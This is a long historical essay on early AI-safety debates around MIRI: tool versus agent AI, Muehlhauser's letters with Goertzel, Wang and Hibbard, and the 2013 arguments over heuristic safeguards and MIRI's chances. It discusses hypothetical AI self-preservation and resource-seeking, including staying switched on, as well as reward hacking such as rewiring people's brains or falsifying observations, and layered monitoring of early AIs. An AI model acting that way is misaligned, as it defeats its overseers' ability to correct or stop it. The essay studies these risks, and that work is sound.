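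Karnofsky said he had picked AIXI only because it was precise, and that ordinary programmers deal with problems like AIXI's all the time. He could read the map Google Maps produced without being able to read its internal calculations. Yudkowsky agreed that AIXI's problems were not universal, but thought Google Maps was far too simple to prove anything. He preferred the example of the film-recommendation program that had won a million-dollar prize from Netflix. It blended 107 algorithms, so its reasons for recommending a film would be much harder to find. He intended to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and expected this to cause perhaps 30% of all the trouble.

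This was the most productive part of the debate, because each of them had to say what he expected a particular design to do, though they still did not agree. Karnofsky guessed that Netflix's prizewinners had good ways of seeing why their program recommended what it did. He asked MIRI for examples of existing software that people could not have developed by running it and inspecting the results. One reader suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another replied that encryption schemes with carefully checked proofs still fail, for instance when an attacker measures how long the computation takes. That supports Karnofsky's original doubts about relying on proof.

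### What readers thought the reply had missed

Several readers thought Yudkowsky was still arguing against an agent rather than a tool. One saw tool AI as ordinary decision support: people describe a small part of the world, such as a road network, and an algorithm finds the best path through it. This reader argued that the description may be wrong and the algorithm clumsy, but such a program could not cause the disasters MIRI feared. The reader would have liked MIRI to start with a plainly safe system and add features until its safety came into doubt. For example, a program that gives career advice to one schoolchild seems harmless, but if every child uses it, it has to select how many of them to steer towards medicine, and which ones.

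That would have made a clearer reply, but this reader was defending something more modest than Karnofsky's proposal. In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky had said that his tool was not necessarily narrow and might design superweapons and cure every disease. Another reader demanded that Yudkowsky show how the route-finding in Google Maps could threaten anyone. This demand had the same problem, because both sides were using Google Maps as an example in an argument about a general AI.

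A stronger criticism concerned the list of people who had not thought of tool AI. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to investigate tools as a possibly safer design. The reader pointed out that few AI researchers had thought of Friendly AI either, so if that was a reason to ignore tools, it was also a reason to ignore MIRI's own programme. Richard Loosemore was among the commenters on the original essay.

Readers also argued over the word "oracle". Yudkowsky had called Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle", although Karnofsky had explicitly distinguished tools from oracles. One commenter insisted that an oracle had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, and that Karnofsky had confused it with any AI in a box. Another replied that the usual meaning hardly mattered, since Karnofsky was describing a system without such a goal. The second commenter was right about what Karnofsky meant,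 but Yudkowsky's label made it easy to confuse that with the separate question of whether anyone can build such a system.

### What MIRI conceded

In July, Muehlhauser (2012) answered the rest of the essay in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He argued that Karnofsky's fear of a supposedly Friendly AI mattered only if there was a safer alternative. If tools were not much safer, he said, the objection showed only that Friendliness theory would reduce the risk without removing it, as MIRI had always said. Karnofsky disagreed in the comments, arguing that even if tools turned out no safer, MIRI's approach could still be worse than others that nobody had thought of yet. He seems right, because his doubts about an untested plan do not depend on tool AI.

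Muehlhauser also pointed out that people have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might then build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that tools alone would solve the problem.

MIRI conceded more about its writing and management than about tool AI. Muehlhauser had read a draft of the essay and told Karnofsky that some of his complaints were correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, and that the others were mistaken but had not yet been answered clearly in writing. He counted the argument about tool AI among the mistaken ones. In July Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI's arguments were often vague, and wrote that a Friendly AI team "may very well use 'Tool AI'" in its research if it found a safe way to do so.

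He described MIRI's purpose more broadly than Karnofsky had understood it. He wrote that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on FOOM, because machines that are easy to copy and improve would come to do most work anyway. In a later comment he added that a self-improving agent guided by CEV was only one approach under consideration. It is unclear how much of this was new and how much MIRI had never written down. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and replied that a narrow research group can be judged by its results, but one that promises to do whatever reduces the risk has to show that its staff are exceptionally capable.

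MIRI's research plans changed little at first. Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky that he meant to write up problems like the one about gliders. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, this was still on his list of next tasks at the October 2013 strategy meeting.

### Karnofsky's change of mind, and tools that became agents

In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky had already written of AI's "enormous risks and upsides" and called it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But in September 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and one of the issues was how important the risks of advanced AI were. He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry, and the difference between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of them. He stopped believing they had such reasons after getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they received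 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This has little to do with Yudkowsky's points about search algorithms and self-fulfilling reports, so the 2012 reply can't explain much of the change.

In an essay the same month, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that even if tools are safe, people will have strong reasons to replace them with agents, a point Yudkowsky had only touched on. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each order will lose money to one that doesn't. Gwern added that agents should also become better at thinking, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to use other software. Karnofsky's tool has a fixed set of data and would learn more slowly. Gwern answered Karnofsky's proposal more directly than most of Yudkowsky's reply did, because he granted that a tool might work as Karnofsky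 described and explained why its owners would not be content with it.

The debate continued long after MIRI's exchange with Karnofsky. *Practically a book review*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed a newer argument about tools and agents between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky still held that a powerful search for plans is dangerous even if people carry out the plans themselves. When members of the EA Forum asked in 2023 whose prediction had been better, one thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models had turned out far more general than supporters of tool AI expected but hardly acted as agents.

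The remark about agents was soon out of date. That same spring, programmers were connecting language models to short loops that prompted the model for the next step, carried it out and prompted it again, much like Tallinn's master program. By 2026, companies routinely ran the same models that answered questions in a chat window as agents that wrote and executed code for hours with little supervision. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but Tallinn had seen how easily they could recombine them.

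## Muehlhauser's published dialogues with Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard

In the months around Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser exchanged letters about AI safety with Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard. The exchange with Wang took two weeks, the one with Hibbard three months and the one with Goertzel nearly four. Muehlhauser posted the finished letters on LessWrong, with the Goertzel exchange in two parts, and readers commented underneath.

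Every exchange began with six statements that both writers accepted, including that general AI was likely this century, that it could be a catastrophe or the best thing ever to happen to humanity, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Wang accepted the list only on condition that they first settled what "general AI" meant. Muehlhauser then asked Wang and Hibbard whether they would speed up research on safety and slow down research on making AI more capable. Wang called this wrong. Hibbard wanted more safety research, but thought nobody could slow down progress in AI because businesses, armies and medical researchers had such strong reasons to want it.

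### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, argued first about probability theory and then about an imaginary AI that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel, whose AI project was OpenCog, thought this goal was too stupid for a highly intelligent machine to keep. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected real minds to run partly on other processes and to drift away from some goals. Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by human standards and that the machine would probably not change it.

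Goertzel complained that MIRI had no rigorous argument for what he called its "Scary Idea", that a general AI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness will almost certainly kill everyone, though he admitted that he had no rigorous argument either. He recalled that Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser's co-author, had told his students this in a guest lecture in 2010. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. He objected that nobody was planning to build a random mind. He meant to build a roughly human-like one with benevolent goals and raise it carefully. By his account, Salamon then retreated to the much weaker claim that the risk was not zero.

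Goertzel asked MIRI to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the view was common at the institute but that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument. This was a large concession, because the Scary Idea was MIRI's main reason for considering researchers like Goertzel dangerous.

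They next discussed the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would by default try to preserve themselves and gather resources. Goertzel thought this held only if many separate AIs competed for resources, as animals do in evolution. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser denied that the argument needed any competition, and preferred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. He also held that many agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with a wide range of final goals.

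Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It will calculate more digits with ten computers than with one, and none after someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to get more computers and to stay on, even if it is the only AI in the world. This seems to answer Goertzel's point about competition.

Goertzel had a second objection, which Muehlhauser answered less well. Bostrom had written "wide range", which is much weaker than "nearly all feasible" goals. Even if most conceivable goals give an AI a reason to seize resources, that doesn't settle what an AI will do if people have designed and raised it to be kind. Goertzel thought that in practice intelligence and goals depend heavily on each other, and that a superintelligence connected to the real world would probably lose interest in pi. One reader replied that plenty of intelligent people spend their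 lives proving theorems about pi and building supercomputers to calculate it. That is a good answer to the claim that pi is too dull, but those people also care about other things, so they don't show that a mind could care only about pi.

Muehlhauser argued that rules against seeking power would fail because a superhuman planner would look for a way around them. Goertzel doubted that such a mind would be a planner. He said calling it an "optimizer" was like a dog thinking of a human as something that eats and mates. Muehlhauser then told readers to study Bostrom's paper and gave Goertzel the last word. Goertzel said that both sides' intuitions were much stronger than their arguments. He included his own belief that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He thought an intuition was enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's required a far better argument.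 That is true of most projects, but less obviously true of one that might harm people who never agreed to it.

### Wang's adaptive machine

Wang, who had designed a reasoning system called NARS, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which has unlimited resources, is not intelligent by this definition. In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Wang argued that most of MIRI's conclusions were about systems like AIXI and had little to do with NARS or most other projects. Muehlhauser replied that his own definition, the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, covered both kinds of system.

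Wang mainly argued that an adaptive system begins with the goals its designers give it, then derives others from beliefs it forms through experience. For example, a robot told to keep greenhouse plants healthy may learn that plants need water and adopt the goal of storing water. It lacks the time to check each decision against the health of the plants, so it may keep storing water after the plants have died. Wang concluded that designers could not control such a system's goals unless they also controlled everything that happened to it. He thought safety would come mainly from education, and that researchers would have to learn how to educate an AI by working with "baby" AIs. He didn't think education could guarantee safety, because even a well-meaning system can do damage through ignorance in a new situation.

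He also asked where the right goals would come from, given that people agree on almost nothing. Muehlhauser said the most promising approach was for the AI to learn human values and extrapolate them, as in CEV. He accepted that Friendly AI had serious conceptual problems and even looked impossible at the time, but thought hard problems often look impossible before someone has the key insight.

Muehlhauser distinguished final goals from instrumental ones, such as storing water, and agreed that instrumental goals adapt. But he argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so an advanced AI would have a reason to protect them. This argument works for an agent that can foresee and prevent changes to its goals. Wang had said that a real system would often lack the knowledge and resources to do that, so Muehlhauser was partly assuming what Wang denied.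 Wang did not point this out. He wrote the next day that they had made their different beliefs clear, and ended the exchange.

The Wang dialogue got 34 points, about twice as many as the second Goertzel instalment, and its readers disagreed about who had done better. One, who claimed no expertise, found Wang much more convincing because his points made sense by themselves, while Muehlhauser's depended on jargon and on a long chain of reasoning by Yudkowsky that AI researchers had not vetted. Someone replied that common sense is misleading here, because no amount of education would make people as self-sacrificing as worker ants. Other readers criticised Muehlhauser's manner. He had sent a professor many links, several to LessWrong posts, and had quoted what Yudkowsky once "proclaimed", which one reader found alienating and possibly condescending.

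Another reader complained that Wang had assumed, without evidence, that a new AI would resemble a child. A reply said this complaint perfectly summed up the rift between LessWrong's view of AI and more mainstream ones. Researchers who try to copy the brain's learning algorithms find it obvious that the result will start out like a child, a view that Jacob Cannell later developed in posts about learning machines. A commenter on the first Goertzel dialogue had similarly noticed that LessWrong readers tended to imagine a computer program, while Goertzel imagined something closer to a person. The commenter wanted each side to start from the kind of AI the other had in mind.

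Some readers thought that if education is the only way to make an AI safe, that may be a good reason not to build one, since people are often bad at educating children. Wang had not drawn this conclusion from his argument. One reader objected that an AI would only have to turn out as decent as the average person, and another then asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be. Neither Wang nor Muehlhauser had discussed this question in their letters.

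### Hibbard's first proposal and the smiley faces

Hibbard had been proposing that machines learn human values since *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in a computer graphics journal. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then make what these machines had learned the permanent values of more powerful machines, which would be rewarded whenever people were happy.

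Yudkowsky quoted this proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006 and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence could surely tell a picture from a person. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that this was a general problem with learning from examples. He had illustrated it with an often-told story about an army neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks that had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers get no chance to mark them as wrong before it becomes too powerful to correct.

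In his second reply, Yudkowsky argued that an AI can tell two things apart without classifying them the way people want. If the trainers show the AI three human smiles as good examples and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones, the rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit. The AI can tell a smiley face from a person and still follow the second rule. More computing power doesn't help, because both rules fit the examples equally well.

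Hibbard answered that people overwhelmingly agree on what a human is, and that an intelligent machine would learn this consensus if its reward depended on agreeing with them. But Yudkowsky had already pointed out that such a machine might count tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard's answer therefore only replaced the problem of recognising happiness with the problem of recognising agreement.

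Hibbard did withdraw part of his 2001 proposal. In his answer to Yudkowsky's first email, Hibbard (2006) no longer wanted to fix the machine's idea of happiness permanently and preferred that it keep learning. He had already made this change in a 2004 paper, so Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter can't have caused it. His stated reason was that people might evolve into other physical forms, and the machine should still recognise them. In a public summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth, arguing that the smiley-face story requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face. Yudkowsky reused the 2001 passage at the start of a later post, *Magical Categories*.

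### From rewards to a model of the world

By the time he wrote to Muehlhauser, Hibbard had submitted a paper on a related problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that many agents would choose to falsify their own observations if that raised their reward. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate its utility from the state of the model.

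In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts a variable that it can observe directly. The variable works like a switch that may change position every fourth step. The agent can also feed itself false readings of the switch, but its points depend on the switch as the agent models it. If they depended on the readings, the agent could make every reading match its prediction and always score 1. With true readings, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With false readings it averages only 0.5, so it has no reason to deceive itself. Hibbard acknowledged that two examples were not a general proof. The designers also have to describe in advance what the agent should look for in its model, such as people and their health, and the description may not match anything it finds.

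In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argued that human values are part of the world, so any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn them. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He said that a machine may understand what people want without caring about it, and that nobody knew how to write "learn human values and maximise them" as a utility function. Hibbard agreed that combining many people's inconsistent wishes posed hard problems. But he expected a broad range of solutions to give human extinction the worst possible value, because he thought every reasonable person does. He worried more that AI would faithfully serve a few rich and powerful people.

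Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many would prefer extinction without much suffering to the status quo. He added that the machine would still need to know what counts as a human. Hibbard dropped the word "broad" and changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal negative". He also pointed out that he had never said this was true of almost any utility function, and Muehlhauser apologised for misreading him.

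### What Hibbard credited to his critics

Two months after the dialogue ended, Hibbard (2012) admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his original proposal was wrong, because the AI would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited this point to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, not to Yudkowsky. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot now that he had found the real error.

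The two criticisms are different. In Yudkowsky's story the machine has learned the wrong idea of happiness, while in Hutter's and Dewey's it may have the right idea and still operate on people's brains. But both are about a machine that gets its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and Hibbard could have been more generous about that. He already knew Dewey's paper when Muehlhauser quoted it to him in their dialogue in April, since he had cited it in 2011.

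In December 2012, Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* replaced the old proposal with a two-agent design.

1. Many separate programs of about human intelligence talk with people. The first agent watches but takes no action in the world.
2. From the history *h* of what it has seen, this agent chooses the program *q* with the highest value of P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|) as its model of the world. |*q*| is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit divides the score by four.
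3. The second agent uses the model to simulate each living person, shows the simulated person a possible future and asks for a rating between 0 and 1.
4. It combines the ratings, giving more weight to gains for the least satisfied people, and acts to raise the average.

Step 3 corrects the 2001 proposal by having people as they are now rate the future. Suppose the AI can either cure a patient, who would then rate her life at 0.8, or operate on her brain so that she rates anything at 1. An AI that used her future ratings would operate. Step 3 instead uses ratings from a model of her present self, which might be 0.1 for the operation and 0.8 for the cure, so the AI would cure her.

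Hibbard didn't claim to have proved that the second agent was safe. Yudkowsky's problem of the two rules also remains, because the simulated people have to judge futures very unlike anything in the history the first agent learned from.

The paper thanks Muehlhauser for helpful discussions and cites his survey of psychological research to show that people can't write down their own values accurately. It also claims that every sane person gives "nearly minimal value" to human extinction, with the same qualification Hibbard had added in June after Muehlhauser objected. This small change is the clearest sign that a dialogue affected someone's technical work.

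Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, reported that MIRI gave the prize for technical progress as well as for raising awareness. MIRI was evidently willing to honour a design that learned human values, at least when its author expressed it in the mathematics of ideal agents. The title page of Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists MIRI among his affiliations. The book credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about AIs that pursue simple instructions harmfully, but it credits Hutter and Dewey for identifying the flaw in the 2001 proposal. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that the prize-winning paper was largely forgotten, but that he felt vindicated because the AI researcher Stuart Russell had since published very similar ideas.

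### Letters compared with open threads

Hibbard had argued about similar questions with Yudkowsky in 2006. That exchange went out to four mailing lists and ended with an accusation of bad faith, though Yudkowsky had offered to link to Hibbard's rebuttal and Hibbard had accepted one of Yudkowsky's phrases. In his 2012 letters to Muehlhauser, Hibbard revised his claim twice and called the exchange useful. The letter format may have helped, since the two men sometimes took weeks to answer and nobody else joined in. But Muehlhauser was also more patient than Yudkowsky and had invited Hibbard to write, so the format doesn't fully explain the difference.

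The letter format also made it easy to leave a difficult point unresolved. When Muehlhauser asked Hibbard why he worried less about the technical problem, Hibbard attributed it to different intuitions. Wang ended his exchange just after Muehlhauser raised the question of final goals, and Muehlhauser deferred to Bostrom's paper on Goertzel's point about "wide range". Karnofsky had faced more persistent questioning in the thread under Yudkowsky's reply, where he had to say exactly what his tool would compute and print. Wang and Goertzel barely changed their views of Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser's one large concession was about what MIRI had published, not whether the Scary Idea was true.

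## Fox, Sotala and others on heuristic safety and MIRI's chances

Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard each had their own ideas about AI to defend against MIRI, but in 2013 people who shared most of MIRI's worries asked whether its plan was likely to work. Joshua Fox, an unpaid MIRI research associate, started in January with a LessWrong post he wrote with Kaj Sotala, whom MIRI had hired the year before. In August, Peter Hurford (2013), who was comparing charities, asked in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* for the basis of Yudkowsky's statements that MIRI had a "medium" chance of success. His question drew 146 comments, and the most persistent critic in the thread was Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI.

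### A 40% chance of 40% safety

Fox and Sotala thought the first general AI would probably be a heuristic AGI, meaning one built from methods that work in practice, without proof of how it will behave. Its builders would not have to wait for a theory of Friendliness, so MIRI might finish an excellent theory too late for anyone to use it. Fox and Sotala therefore wanted researchers to also work on safeguards, even imperfect ones, for heuristic systems.

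They compared a 10% chance of full safety with a 40% chance of 40% safety. The expected values are 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10 and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, so the imperfect safeguards are better. They would still be better if they were only 30% safe, since 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12.

Researchers could do both kinds of work, although the comparison treats them as alternatives. If they did both and needed the safeguards only when the theory failed, the total chance of success would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.244. But MIRI had only a handful of researchers, and any time they spent on safeguards would have left less time for the theory.

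### Small failures that add up

Yudkowsky replied that the real chance of safety in such cases was close to zero, because a self-improving AI's goals have to survive every change it makes to itself. If it modifies itself *N* times, and each modification has the same independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals, the chance that its goals survive them all is (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Modifications (*N*) | Chance of failure at each (*p*) | Chance that the goals survive |
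|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.005% |

For a 90% chance of surviving a billion modifications, *p* can be at most about one in ten billion. Nobody could establish this by testing, because 95% confidence would require roughly thirty billion trials without a failure. This explains much of MIRI's interest in proof. A proof might cover all the modifications at once, so the risk would not accumulate. MIRI's researchers called one version of the problem "tiling", because each version of the AI should build a successor that matches it in the important respects, like the next tile on a floor.

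The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same. If the first modification has a 1% chance of failure and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total chance of failure is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which stays below 2% however many modifications the AI makes. The chance might well fall like this if each new version is better than the last at checking its own changes. It might also rise, since later versions would be more complicated. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to ask how *p* changes over time, but it doesn't show that every heuristic safeguard is worthless.

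Sotala answered that the dispute was really about FOOM. If an AI improves slowly, people have time to examine each new version and go back to the old one if something has gone wrong. If they caught nine out of ten corrupted versions, the chance of surviving 100 modifications, each with a 1% chance of failure, would rise from 37% to about 90%. Over a billion modifications it would make no difference, because even a 0.1% chance of failure each time leaves practically no hope. Sotala seems right that people's estimates of heuristic safety depended mostly on how fast they expected AI to improve.

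Yosarian2, a commenter on Hurford's post, put the chance of FOOM at only 10–20%. He doubted that an AI with an IQ of 90 to 100 could quickly turn itself into one with an IQ of 300, since people of that intelligence can't do it either. He thought that if progress was slower, later work would make most of MIRI's early research obsolete, and nobody would need a flawless solution before the first useful general AI. He put MIRI's chance of a big direct impact at about 5%, which he considered well worth the cost.

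### Using early AIs to make later ones safe

Shulman thought that people could restrain an AI that was not vastly more capable than they were, much as they restrain each other from crime. They would have some advantages, because they could change the AI's desires, test copies of it and read its internal states. Such AIs could then help with the remaining research. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, he argued, then 100 to 500 AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should need less than a month. At that speed, work that would take people 50 years takes about 15 days, even without the extra workers.

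Wei Dai, who thought the problems might exceed human ability, called this plan quite risky because people could check very little of the work if the AIs did fifty years of it in a month. He also expected the AIs to be better at technical problems than at the philosophical ones he considered central, so they would do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe.

Shulman suggested giving the AIs small tasks that people could check. An AI might look for a proof of a lemma that another program could verify, or predict how useful a researcher would find each of ten papers. The researcher would then read and rate one of the ten at random, and the AI would earn a score for its prediction about that paper. Because the AI could not know which paper that would be, it would have a reason to predict all ten ratings accurately.

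Dai replied that people would still be doing much, perhaps most, of the work, which was inconsistent with finishing in a month. Shulman answered that the AIs could combine many small tasks and check each other, while people randomly inspected the results. He agreed that the biggest challenge was that someone else might use similar AIs to build a much stronger one before the safety work was done. How serious this would be depended on how much the early AIs sped up safety research and how well countries cooperated.

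This was a more specific defence of gradual safety work than the 40% figure, and came from inside MIRI. Shulman offered his plan as one of several reasons to doubt that humanity was almost certain to be destroyed unless MIRI succeeded, though he did not claim the plan was risk-free.

### Several imperfect layers

In the January discussion, Gwern argued for using several fallible safeguards together, since an AI would have to get past all of them to cause a disaster. If each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

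That figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and the main objection was that they would fail together. The same people may have designed all three and misunderstood the same thing each time, or an AI clever enough to defeat one may be clever enough to defeat the rest. If a shared weakness lets an action past all three safeguards in one case in twenty, the combined failure rate is about 5%, or fifty times the first estimate. This is still better than the 10% failure rate of a single safeguard, but adding a fourth with the same weakness would hardly help.

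A proof of Friendliness could fail too. roystgnr, a commenter in the August thread, pointed out that someone had only recently produced a provably correct compiler for the programming language C, and had exposed a number of bugs in the industry's standard compilers in the process. A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions. If it makes a mistake, a program proved Friendly may not be Friendly when it runs. A defective processor or a cosmic ray could have the same effect.

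This is a strong argument for Fox and Sotala's proposal, because MIRI would need imperfect safeguards even if its own plan worked. In 2026, AI laboratories likewise train their models to behave well, restrict what the models can access and monitor what they do, because none of these safeguards is dependable alone.

Fox ended with a list of questions for the institute, which Muehlhauser answered. The two largely agreed about which kind of AI would come first, since Muehlhauser also expected it to use a patchwork of methods.

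### What "medium probability" meant

Hurford's question mattered to donors because Yudkowsky rejected the argument that people should support MIRI for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. His case for MIRI depended on a reasonably large chance of success. In the thread, he said that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI. He thought it was dangerous for MIRI to aim for anything less, because people who saw their job as lecturing others would probably never face the hardest problems. But he would not consider his life wasted if MIRI closed and someone else used its work.

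He was optimistic mainly because almost nobody else was working on the problem. He wrote that it is hard to make a difference by pulling on a rope when many people are already pulling, but that this was "not a well-tugged rope". He thought people would expect workshops and researchers to make progress on an ordinary mathematical problem, and that they expected failure here only because the problem was so important.

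A user called Furcas replied that progress was not the same as success. MIRI had one attempt, and it was racing against researchers whose problem was easier because they did not have to make their AI Friendly. If one of them finished first, it would not matter that MIRI was 80% of the way there. This criticism seems fair. A neglected problem is a good place to look for progress, but its neglect doesn't show whether the work will take ten years or a hundred.

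Hurford made a related objection to the case for MIRI. Even if superintelligence is certain to shape the future and MIRI is one of the few groups working on it, MIRI's work might have no effect. Rain, the supporter he was answering, had put MIRI's chances at about 10% but admitted that he could not break the number down.

Shulman's own estimate was lower. He thought MIRI had reduced the risk of a catastrophe by less than 10% but was still worth funding. A 10% chance of saving the world would be worth trillions of dollars, and governments and philanthropists had funded work with much smaller chances. For example, they had spent more than $100 million on tracking asteroids, although the yearly risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was about one in 100 million. Most laboratories working on malaria vaccines will not invent one either. On this view, MIRI could have admitted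 that its chance of success was low and still made a case for donations.

Wei Dai added that a small chance of a huge benefit is a good reason to act only if the work does no harm. He thought that MIRI's research on decision theory and on uncertainty about mathematics might bring dangerous AI closer. Yudkowsky was unconvinced that the work could be harmful on balance, and said that results of that kind should mostly stay unpublished. Dai answered that every researcher building general AI was equally unconvinced that their own work could be harmful, and that secrets are hard to keep.

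### Shulman's comparison with great scientists

Yudkowsky said he did not know how to estimate the probability of a feat like building a Friendly AI, and that people could work it out after MIRI had succeeded. He called his attitude "heroic epistemology". He objected when people judged a project by its reference class, the group of similar earlier projects, and concluded that nobody should expect to do better than the rest of the group. He argued that the same reasoning would have ruled out Apple, Google, and his own plan to write the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world and use it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

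Shulman did not hold the view Yudkowsky was attacking. He was willing to single out individuals when there was evidence. He had known Mark Zuckerberg at college before Facebook existed, and had estimated Zuckerberg's expected future wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars, based on his intelligence, ambition and record. Shulman could also believe that a gifted young scientist had a good chance of winning a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. But he would need far more evidence to believe the same person would do such work ten times, because nobody ever had.

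Shulman thought that MIRI's plan required a small team to make many major discoveries, combine them into a working AI and finish before the rest of the world. Even the productivity of John von Neumann, Alan Turing, Judea Pearl or Albert Einstein would not make success likely, he argued. He added that he would be quite surprised if Yudkowsky's mathematics reached the level of the best people in the field, since Yudkowsky's strengths were more verbal.

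MIRI's chances depended on many questions, such as how hard general AI is, how hard it is to make it Friendly, how capable other researchers and governments are, and how productive a small team can be. Shulman's strongest point was that Yudkowsky's answers nearly all made MIRI more important, while other people's answers made it more important in some cases and less in others. If MIRI needed five independent conditions to hold, each would need a probability of about 63% just to give it a 10% chance, and someone slightly too optimistic about each could greatly overestimate its chances.

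Shulman noted that Yudkowsky had picked Apple and Google after they succeeded. He estimated that, on the evidence available at the start, Apple had a medium chance of doing quite well and perhaps one chance in 100 to 1,000 of reaching its eventual size. He also listed several of Yudkowsky's abandoned projects, including a programming language and a plan to build an AI by 2015, before wars with nanotechnology could break out. The fan fiction was the one success among Yudkowsky's several attempts to spread his ideas about rationality.

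Yudkowsky said he had thought the search company Quixey was doomed because its idea was not good enough, while Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, had said its founder would succeed at anything he tried. By 2013 the company had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, so he trusted Vassar's judgment more. Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar say similar things about a number of people, and that most of them had not done as well. Quixey closed in 2017.

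### A test that both could accept

Yudkowsky then asked Shulman to name the first thing he thought MIRI could not do, so that MIRI's doing it would count against Shulman's way of estimating. Shulman said he would stop complaining if a small MIRI team made two advances as big as Pearl's causal networks, which represent how some events cause others. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI should not make discoveries of that size public, though it might show them to a trusted committee. Under that policy, most donors could never have seen the best evidence that MIRI was succeeding.

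Shulman also proposed that a jury of AI experts judge the results of MIRI's workshops, as far as possible without knowing whose work they were reading. If MIRI proved many times more productive than researchers with similar or better credentials, he would admit that his model was badly wrong, but he doubted that Yudkowsky would predict such a result. Alternatively, Yudkowsky could list MIRI's plans for the next one, three and five years, and Shulman would pick something from the list.

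Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything without overwhelming evidence. He believed they would have wrongly rejected the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, molecular nanotechnology, and freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Shulman pointed out that nanotechnology was far behind the schedule of its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, and that a National Academy of Sciences panel had found it possible, so it was a poor example of experts unfairly dismissing an idea.

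They did not agree on a test. Nobody tried Shulman's jury, which would have shown whether MIRI's researchers were unusually productive, one of the points in dispute. It would not have measured MIRI's chance of saving the world.

Another user, Shmi, asked which outside experts could assess MIRI for a rich donor. Yudkowsky said he did not know. In his view, people who had spent years on the subject tended to be sympathetic already, and most others made up an answer on the spot. Muehlhauser named four scientists he would accept if they spent hundreds of hours on the arguments, including Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook.

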